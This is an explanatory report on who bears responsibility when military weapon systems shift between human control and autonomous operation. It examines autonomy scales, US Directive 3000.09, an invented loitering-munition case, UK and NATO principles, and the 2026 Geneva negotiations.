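# Who answers when a military system changes its level of autonomy

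## Levels of autonomy, transitions between them, and what authority and responsibility mean

Many military systems can switch between human control and operating on their own. A pilot on the ground can steer a drone over a town and then let the software fly it home. An air-defence crew can approve every shot on a quiet day, then switch its battery to automatic fire when more missiles arrive than people can handle. A system's *level of autonomy* is how much of a task it does without a person, and it ranges from full manual control to action with no human input. A change from one level to another during use is a *transition*.

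Transitions make it harder to determine who answers for harm. When a soldier aims a weapon, fires it and hits the wrong thing, investigators know whom to ask first. But if software took over part of the work ten seconds earlier, the person at the controls may have been unable to change the outcome. The commander who allowed the switch may have been miles away, and the engineer who wrote the software may have finished it years before. Armed forces' rules on autonomy mostly classify systems by the human's role and contain little about who holds authority while that role is changing. Some philosophers and lawyers fear a *responsibility gap*, in which no person meets the conditions of responsibility for a harm, although it seems that someone should.

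The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) uses "automation" for systems that behave predictably and "autonomy" for those that are harder to predict, but acknowledges that users often cannot see the difference.

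### How people describe a level

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate the manipulators and sensors of undersea vehicles, and set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Later authors usually reprint the scale with slightly different wording, roughly as follows.

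| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | Vetoing |
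| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | Waiting to hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. A level 5 system attacks only if the operator approves, while a level 6 system attacks unless the operator vetoes it, so at level 6 the attack goes ahead even if the operator is distracted, overloaded or dead.

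Soldiers and diplomats mostly use a coarser shorthand. With a human *in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves, which covers the scale up to level 5. With a human *on the loop*, it acts unless a supervisor stops it, which covers level 6 and arguably level 7, where the supervisor can at least call off the next shot. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene in time, if at all. The shorthand is useful, but it doesn't measure how much thought the person contributes. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) cites a remark by the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement.

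Both the scale and the shorthand treat the task as a single thing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four stages to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it, and each has its own range from manual to fully automatic. A missile crew may have a radar that sweeps the sky unaided, software that labels each track as friend or enemy, an officer who alone decides whether to shoot, and a missile that steers itself after launch. The decision stage is then manual and the other three are highly automatic.

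Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon's functions differently, into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, and their examples show that autonomy can vary widely between functions of the same weapon. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, and in some cases navigates itself, but a person picks the target. The Samsung sentry gun finds targets on its own with motion detectors, but its trigger, navigation and mobility are not autonomous. Asking which of the two weapons is more autonomous would probably tell us little.

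In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, treated this difficulty as an objection to levels of autonomy as such. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, reviewed many of the studies of these levels that the department had funded and judged them unhelpful to designers and in some respects counterproductive. The task force argued that a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous and some sequential, and that each may divide the work between person and computer differently at a given time. One system can therefore be at several levels at once. A patrolling drone might hold its course by itself while one person points the camera by hand and another approves or rejects a new route proposed by planning software.

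The division of work between people and computers also changes during a mission. Take-off, the main task and the return home each involve different work that can be handed over, and the Defense Science Board expected people and computers to swap initiative and roles between phases as events required. The division varies with rank as well. The vehicle's operator, the section leader who replans the mission and the commander who handles contingencies each have functions they can keep, share or delegate. The board's task force argued that scales of autonomy hide these differences and focus designers on the computer instead of on its collaboration with people. It said the resulting designs are brittle and need extra staff to make up for their gaps. It thought planners had misread Sheridan in particular, treating his vocabulary for the state of the interaction at a given time as a series of levels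 for vehicles to move up.

The task force had a motive for criticizing levels, since its charter was to find ways of using autonomy more aggressively and it worried that talk of levels fed fears of uncontrolled machines. But the guided munition and the sentry gun establish the point about functions regardless of that motive. A level still describes one function at one moment well, but it fails as a label for a whole weapon over a whole mission. "The system went autonomous" is therefore an incomplete account of any incident until someone adds which function passed from a person to the system, and when.

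People remain involved even at the highest levels of autonomy. The Defense Science Board held that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a collection of papers for NATO, likewise treat autonomy as a capability within an arrangement of organisations, policies, guidance and human control. Who answers for a system depends as much on that arrangement as on its software.

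### Control, authority, responsibility and accountability

*Control* is the power to influence events as they unfold. It requires perceiving the situation, choosing a response and carrying it out. A soldier who fires without permission has control of the rifle but no authority to use it.

A person can control a weapon without steering it by hand. Puscas lists three forms of control that are now widely accepted in the international debate: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where it operates; and interaction during use, through an interface that lets the operator watch, override or switch off the system. Firlej and Taeihagh similarly distinguish direct control, which concerns how far the system depends on a person while it runs, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how it will perform. Jamming a radio link destroys only direct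 control. The limits that the engineers and the commander set beforehand stay in force, whether that helps or does harm.

*Authority* covers the functions that an organisation assigns to a person or machine and allows it to perform. It includes permission to perform a function and, separately, permission to change who performs it. An airline captain who lets the first officer fly keeps the authority to take back control at any moment. Software on some fighter aircraft has the authority to pull the nose up without the pilot's approval when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

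*Responsibility* means that a person or body must answer for an outcome, whether within an organisation, in law or morally. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A navy may relieve a ship's captain after a grounding that happened while the captain slept and a competent officer had the watch. The captain was responsible within the organisation despite having no control at the time, and may or may not have been morally to blame. Automation routinely produces such cases. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do. When responsibility is separated from the work, people may also start shifting risk to one another. The Defense Science Board listed groups shifting risk or blame between units and ranks as a warning sign that a system's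 designers had divided responsibilities badly.

*Accountability* is the procedure by which someone has to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. A guard who kills a prisoner with no witness present is legally and morally responsible, but is not held to account if nobody investigates. Someone can also be held to account without being responsible, as when a minister explains a failure to parliament and resigns over it despite having had no part in it.

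Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, use these four terms and add *ability*. The addition is useful because people can have formal authority without the means to use it. An operator may have every right to abort a strike but lack the time, information or working radio to do so. A machine may have ability, control and authority, but it can't be punished by a court or shamed by an inquiry, so on the ordinary view responsibility has to rest with people or the organizations they form.

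### How a transition starts, and which way it goes

Transitions between levels of autonomy differ in who or what triggers them and in whether they shift work to the machine or back to a person.

| What starts it | Towards the machine | Back to the human |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Hands a marked target to automatic tracking | Takes manual control or aborts |
| The system | Overrides a pilot to avoid a collision | Stops and asks for help with an object it cannot classify |
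| The radio link | Fails, so that the drone flies home unaided | Returns, so that the operator can steer again |
| A commander's order | Puts an air-defence battery on automatic fire | Requires human approval for every shot again |

When a system loses its communications link, work can shift only from the operator to the system, because the operator can no longer be reached. The system then follows its *link-loss behaviour*, which may be to fly home, circle and wait, destroy itself or carry on with the attack. Returning to base was already a proven capability in 2012, and the Defense Science Board complained that the armed forces made too little use of it. Somebody has to choose among these behaviours in advance, so even when an enemy jammer starts the transition, an engineer or a mission planner has already decided what the system will do.

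A commander can order a change in autonomy on the spot or authorise it hours ahead. The Defense Science Board placed advance authorisation in the opening phase of a mission, when planners can specify which delegations of authority are permissible and what limits apply to the system's actions. The commander may then be off duty, and different people on duty, when the transition happens.

The direction of a transition matters because a computer can take over a function instantly, but handing it back works only if a person is there, notices, understands the situation and still has time to act.

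### Three rules of the law of war

A weapon used in war falls under *international humanitarian law* (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever its level of autonomy. Three IHL rules, which states wrote into the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, bear directly on attacks.

The rule of *distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

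*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attack may be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack is judged by what could be expected when the decision was made, so the death toll alone cannot prove or disprove a breach.

*Precautions in attack* are duties of care. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. An attack must also be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. A change of autonomy level affects this last duty most, because it depends on someone still being able to learn of the problem and stop the weapon.

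### An invented case

An invented case illustrates these terms. A *loitering munition* is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. Three people are involved. The *operator* steers the munition by radio and marks its target. Before launch, the *commander* authorised it to continue autonomously if the radio link failed. During development, the *engineer* set the recognition threshold, which is how closely an object in the camera image must match the target description before the software treats it as a target. A low threshold makes the munition less likely to miss a real target but more likely to accept a false one.

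| Time after launch (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The munition takes off under the operator's control |
| 4:00 | The operator marks a truck as the target |
| 4:20 | Jamming cuts the radio link |
| 4:25 | The munition switches to autonomous operation, as the commander had authorised |
| 4:40 | It loses the truck and locks on to another vehicle |
| 4:50 | It strikes that vehicle and kills civilians |

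In the terms used above, the change at 4:25 is a transition towards the machine. A lost link triggered it, and a commander had permitted it in advance. No person can influence the munition for the thirty seconds from 4:20 until impact. Its mode does not change again after 4:25, but it pursues a target the operator chose until 4:40 and one the software chose for the last ten seconds.

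## What national military rules say about changes of autonomy level

Whether anyone in the munition case broke a military rule depends partly on which armed force launched the munition. The United States has one of the most detailed published national policies on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. The directive binds the department's offices, armed services and commands, and covers how they design, buy, test and use weapons with autonomous functions. It does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. It therefore probably does not cover a loitering munition that can only follow its operator's commands, but it does cover one that can also choose a target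 for itself, from the design stage onwards.

### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides what to attack. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*, meaning they are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The three categories correspond roughly to a human in the loop, out of the loop and on the loop, though the directive doesn't use those terms.

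Many borderline cases depend on the phrase "specific target group". The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes, such as a model of tank. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He considers this definition its most significant clarification because it affects how much autonomy a weapon can have and still count as semi-autonomous. An operator who marks one convoy has selected a specific target group, but if the operator tells the software to attack any truck of a certain make, the weapon is autonomous.

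The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons by what their designers *intend* them to do and autonomous weapons by what they *can* do, so some weapons arguably fit both definitions. For example, a homing missile meant for one truck may also be able to lock on to the car beside it. The directive accepts such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. If a crew fires the same missile into heavy traffic, the missile may in effect select the target, although nobody has changed its mode.

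Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update, in a debate where people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The department's statements partly support that complaint. A defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the department uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive defines a class of weapons that attack without further operator input, sets out how officials may approve them, and does not require an operator in the loop.

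### Weapons with more than one mode

When approving weapons, the department treats one with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny by arguing that crews will mostly use the semi-autonomous mode. Scharre points out that the language on such weapons was new in 2023 and gives the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot air-defence system as examples.

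The weapon must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, it needs approval again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the second, they check that the weapon, its interface and the crew's training have been shown to allow this.

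Four kinds of weapon can skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets and never people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers.

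The second exemption probably covers much of what Aegis and Patriot crews do, even though both systems can fire automatically.

The 2023 version also allows remote supervision. As Scharre explains, the older text exempted a supervised defensive weapon only if people were stationed with it, so they could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The new text exempts a weapon even if people supervise it remotely over a network. If that network fails, they can no longer intervene, and the weapon loses the supervision that qualified it for the exemption. The directive has no rule for this situation beyond its general requirements on failures.

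A completed review covers the weapon as its developers described it. They need a new review if changes to the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take the weapon outside what the officials approved. Switching modes in flight isn't such a change, so the approval stays the same throughout a mission. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. In 2012 the three approving officials had to request a waiver together, but Scharre reads the new wording as letting any one of them request it.

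Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, among others, and asked who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The 2023 text partly answers this question. A working group advises developers who ask, and the acquisition chief must ensure that programmes document any finding that an exemption applies. But Human Rights Watch also cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review, and a Pentagon official who declined in January 2023 to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department still discloses little about how it applies the directive.

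### The clause on lost communications

The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, these weapons would not by themselves select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this requirement. It mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure, alongside jamming and coding errors. The 2012 version also included that item, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in its summary when the directive came out.

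The deletion may have changed less than it seems. Under the 2023 definitions, a weapon that starts choosing its own targets once the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The 2012 rules also allowed a weapon that broke the lost-communications clause if senior officials approved it. Scharre does not discuss the deletion in his notes, which cover only the changes he thought most significant.

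Still, the old clause specified what a semi-autonomous weapon must not do when the link fails. An engineer working from the 2023 text has to infer this from the definition of a category, which depends on what someone intended. Investigators could also use the old clause to judge a weapon's behaviour after a link failure without first establishing anyone's intentions.

### What operators and commanders must do

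Several of the directive's requirements for the interface are relevant to changes of mode. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. A design that met these requirements would show an operator that a function had passed to the software and how to take it back. However, the directive sets no time limit for doing so and does not require the system to wait for the operator to acknowledge the change.

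People who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (the orders that specify when a force may fire). A single sentence sets this duty for all three roles without dividing it among them. If an operator marks the target, a commander permits autonomous pursuit and a second commander takes over the shift before the strike, each owes the same care.

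Heads of combatant commands, who direct US forces in a region or a type of operation, must use weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval. They must also make sure that nobody, without specific approval, uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. The duties of the services that develop weapons include certifying that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and monitoring for changes in the design or environment that call for more tests.

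The directive also incorporates the department's AI ethical principles of 2020. Under the first, personnel are to exercise appropriate judgement and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". This rules out blaming the software as a defence. But the principle applies to everyone in the department, so it does not help decide whether an operator or a commander is responsible.

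### The directive applied to the munition

If a US unit had launched the munition, how the directive applied would depend largely on what the designers meant by autonomous operation. If they meant the munition to continue only against the marked truck, it was semi-autonomous and needed no senior review. Its attack on another vehicle was then a failure that led to an *unintended engagement*, the directive's term for any attack on people or things that the crew and its commanders had not meant to hit. If the designers meant it to look for a substitute once it lost the truck, it had an autonomous mode, and the senior officials should have approved it twice. A combatant commander who used it without that approval, or a waiver, would have breached the directive even if the munition had hit an enemy vehicle.

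| Moment | Provision that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00, launch | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care | How the duty divides among them |
| 4:00, the operator marks the truck | The interface must show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system | Whether the operator must confirm the choice again later |
| 4:20, jamming cuts the link | Designers must reduce failures, including those from jamming, to an acceptable level | What the munition should do without a link |
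| 4:25, the switch | Senior officials must have reviewed any autonomous mode that is not exempt | Who may permit the switch on this mission |
| 4:40, lock on another vehicle | A weapon that cannot finish as its commander and operator intended must break off or obtain operator input | How the software recognises that it has reached this point |
| 4:50, the strike | The definition of an unintended engagement | Who answers for it |

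The provision in the 4:40 row comes closest to preventing the deaths. It requires an engagement to stay within a timeframe, a geographic area and other limits consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or obtain further input from the operator. With the link gone, it cannot obtain input, so it must end the attack. But if the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for the marked truck, it will detect no problem and continue. The munition's behaviour then depends on the engineer's recognition threshold. Scharre points out that the department also requires testing and training only to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will meet these requirements, whereas the 2012 text required measures to "ensure" it.

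The engineer is the hardest of the three people to hold responsible under the directive. It assigns duties to officials and organisations within the department, which excludes an engineer employed by a contractor. Officials can impose requirements on the company by contract, but an investigator would have to find the relevant obligation in that contract.

The directive refers to transitions by name only in its rules on testing. An *operating state* is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status, and a *state transition matrix* describes which states the system can move between. Three variables are enough to distinguish the stages of the munition's attack.

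| State | Period | Radio link | Mode | Who chose the current target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4:00–4:20 | Working | Remote control | Operator |
| B | 4:20–4:25 | Lost | Remote control | Operator |
| C | 4:25–4:40 | Lost | Autonomous | Operator |
| D | 4:40–4:50 | Lost | Autonomous | Software |

The matrix would have a row and a column for each state, with a 1 wherever the munition can pass directly from the row's state to the column's and a 0 elsewhere. The entries for A to B, B to C and C to D are 1. If the link can recover, the entries for B to A, C to A and D to A are also 1. A log that recorded only the mode would not show the change from C to D.

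Testing must identify new operating states that software updates introduce after the weapon's first operational tests. The director of operational testing can require separate tests for each new or revised state, and changes to the matrix may require retesting the whole system. Testers should therefore notice an update that makes the change from C to D possible. But the matrix records only which changes a system can make, not who may order a change, who must learn of it or who answers for what follows.

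### Orders and doctrine in 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required yearly reviews afterward. The department appears to have published no update by early December 2026, which leaves the 2023 version as the latest available. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some new rules may be classified.

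The order requires an update to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but it contains no instruction about changes of mode. A separate paragraph makes commanders and agency heads responsible and accountable, but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as preserving clear lines of accountability, which is broader than what that paragraph provides. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, accountability for AI use now rests within the military chain of command and not with external regulators. The memorandum gives outside parties no right they could enforce in court, so the family of someone killed by the munition could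 not sue under it.

The memorandum's definition of *controllability* could matter more to transitions. It means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, and agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable. Under a literal reading, a munition fails that test whenever it is out of radio contact. The update's drafters will have to decide whether limits set before launch can make up for this. Senator Ruben Gallego is concerned that the revision will loosen control. In a letter to the defense secretary on 12 June, he asked how the department would reduce the risks if a rapid update sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

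By then, the Pentagon had already revised its joint targeting publication, the official procedures for deciding what US forces fire at. It approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The text isn't public, but Bloomberg's reporters reviewed it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or above on the ten-level scale. It also says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Both accounts could be accurate, since the chapter is about future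 systems rather than current ones.

According to an appendix that NDTV quotes, commanders are responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" within their operational area, whatever automated tool a force uses. This assigns responsibility more plainly than anything in Directive 3000.09. "Effects" presumably includes the strike at 4:50, so the commander of the area would answer for it within the organisation, whatever mode the system was in. The appendix does not settle whether that commander must have known of the switch at 4:25, or how far the operator shares the responsibility. It also does not settle whether the commander is criminally liable, which is a question for the law of command responsibility. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

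The department is also reorganising who runs its drones. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported the 30 September announcement of what would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a one-page memo of 30 November that schedules initial operations for October 2027. The memo discusses authority over acquisition and "service-like" functions, and if Congress does not legislate, the secretary can delegate the authorities he has. Vincent's account does not cover who may approve an engagement or change a weapon's mode. The reorganisation could still affect responsibility, because Directive 3000.09 gives design and training duties mainly to the armed services and duties of use to combatant commanders. A command with both kinds of authority would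 have both sets of duties, as Special Operations Command already does.

The department formally has many overseers, but a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog of Congress, suggests that they don't always know their responsibilities. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes answers from officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said that their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. The GAO recommended a clearer account of the responsibilities of the office in charge of AI oversight. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo that isn't binding in the way a directive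 is. But the department would also use continued monitoring to find out whether a weapon behaves differently after a change of autonomy level than it did in tests.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's rules cover artificial intelligence in general rather than weapons specifically. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024, applies to AI across defence, from logistics software to targeting. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them requires clearly established human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. JSP 936 also has defence organisations appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, which gives oversight of AI risk to a named post, whereas the US directive divides that work among a dozen offices. The officer oversees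 how an organisation develops and manages its AI, but isn't on duty when a munition loses its link and may not know that this has happened.

The six principles of responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy are shorter and more general. Allies commit to clear human responsibility for AI applications and to appropriate judgement and care in using them. The governability principle calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The US ethical principles contain nearly the same wording. Both are weak when the communications link fails, because the people who could notice the behaviour cannot deactivate the system.

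The British and NATO texts apply to AI, so they may not cover a simple pre-programmed routine that continues an attack when the signal drops. The US directive would cover it, because its categories depend on who selects the target, not on the kind of software. But the British principle, which calls for defined means of control throughout a system's life, gives critics a stronger basis for demanding a rule about changes of mode than the American phrase about appropriate judgement does.

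### Flexible standards and the missing name

The US Department of Defense has used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012 but has never specified what level is appropriate. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the US government defended the phrase by arguing that no single level of judgement suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. An air-defence crew facing a salvo of missiles may protect more people by letting the battery fire automatically, while an operator hunting one truck in a town usually has time to look again. Requiring human approval for every shot would be suitable when hunting the truck but could be fatal during the missile attack. The Geneva drafts' wording on context-appropriate control follows similar reasoning.

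Flexible wording also lasts longer. Horowitz, who was assigned to update the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies. Senator Mike Rounds also told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) welcomed the revised directive because it turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow, without adding major limits on development.

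Critics object that rules which are flexible about the amount of judgement also leave open who exercises it. None of these published texts requires an armed force to name the person who may permit a change of mode, to tell that person when the change happens, or to record who answered for the weapon before and after it. A 2026 Senate bill wouldn't fill this gap. According to NOTUS, it would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement, but wouldn't define that judgement.

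The argument from context doesn't really address this complaint. How much a person must know and decide can reasonably differ between a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town, but in either case a commander can name in the order the person who permits the switch. A better defense of the directive is that a department-wide policy on developing and approving weapons is the wrong place for such detail. Rules of engagement and unit procedures may already name that person for particular weapons, but armed forces seldom publish them.

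## What states agreed and failed to agree in Geneva

A treaty could require armed forces to name the person who may permit a change of mode, which the American, British and NATO rules do not. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate rules for weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The convention has 128 parties, and the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* stresses that they include all the major military powers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which began work in 2017.

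In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, people must remain responsible, throughout a weapon's life cycle, for decisions to use it, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report* shows that the group had already agreed on this a year earlier. The principle is now uncontroversial, but like the Pentagon's ethical principle on responsibility, it does not help investigators choose between the operator, the commander and the engineer. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds the condition, shared by many states, that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon.

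### Three texts in nine months

From 2024 to 2026 the group had a mandate to formulate elements of an "instrument" without prejudging its nature, which left open whether the result would bind anyone. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December, provided that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. The phrase lets the form and timing of control vary with the situation. To give it content, the text listed measures that states should take:

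- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

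The draft report that went to the final session kept most of this in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the paragraph's components, including an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. The draft dropped the limit to military objects but added paragraph 39(c), which, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC urged states to keep both paragraphs.

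On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of automatic transcripts without official status, contains his explanation of the changes. The next evening he stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for finishing late without missing a deadline, and the group adopted its report early on 5 September, dated the 4th. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported a day later that the text was not yet public. The chair's later presentation, the delegations' statements and Human Rights Watch describe its main contents and cuts.

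| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft before the last session | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Mission parameters | The system may not significantly modify them without human intervention | Only a human may change them | Still covered, though Türkiye reads the provision as allowing autonomy within parameters that a human authorised |
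| Understanding the system | Users can adequately anticipate and control its effects | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | All four terms gone; its use and anticipated effects must be understandable |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | A human assesses them | Removed |
| Design and development | States take the rules into account at these stages | The same | References removed |

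### What an investigator loses

The removal of paragraph 39(c) matters most for reconstructing a change in the level of autonomy. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Pakistan's delegate said a commander can judge an attack in advance only if the system is predictable, so that people can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable, so that it behaves that way consistently. After the attack, he said, nobody can establish individual accountability or investigate effectively without traceability and explainability. He called the paragraph's four terms the "load-bearing connection" between the paragraphs on control and those on accountability.

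In the United Nations record of the same day, the British delegate pointed out that technical users generally take "traceability" to mean the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs. Other readers might take it to mean the ability to follow a strike back to the person who ordered it. For the munition, the technical meaning would cover the software version, the recognition threshold and how closely each vehicle matched the target description at 4:40. Without these details, investigators may know that the munition changed targets but not why. They would look to the engineer if the threshold was set too low, or question the commander's decision to launch if there was dense smoke over the road.

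Russia objected that it did not understand what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. The objection has some merit. Britain also said that predictability, explainability and traceability have no distinct legal meaning, and would have kept only explainability in the disputed sentence. Australia and Singapore wanted the text to require "adequate" or "sufficient" predictability, a qualifier that the chair had deleted because he thought it ambiguous. But a definition or a qualifier would have met these concerns without removing the requirement. The remaining requirement, as the chair described it in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A manual and a series of tests might meet this requirement even if the munition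 kept no record of its last flight.

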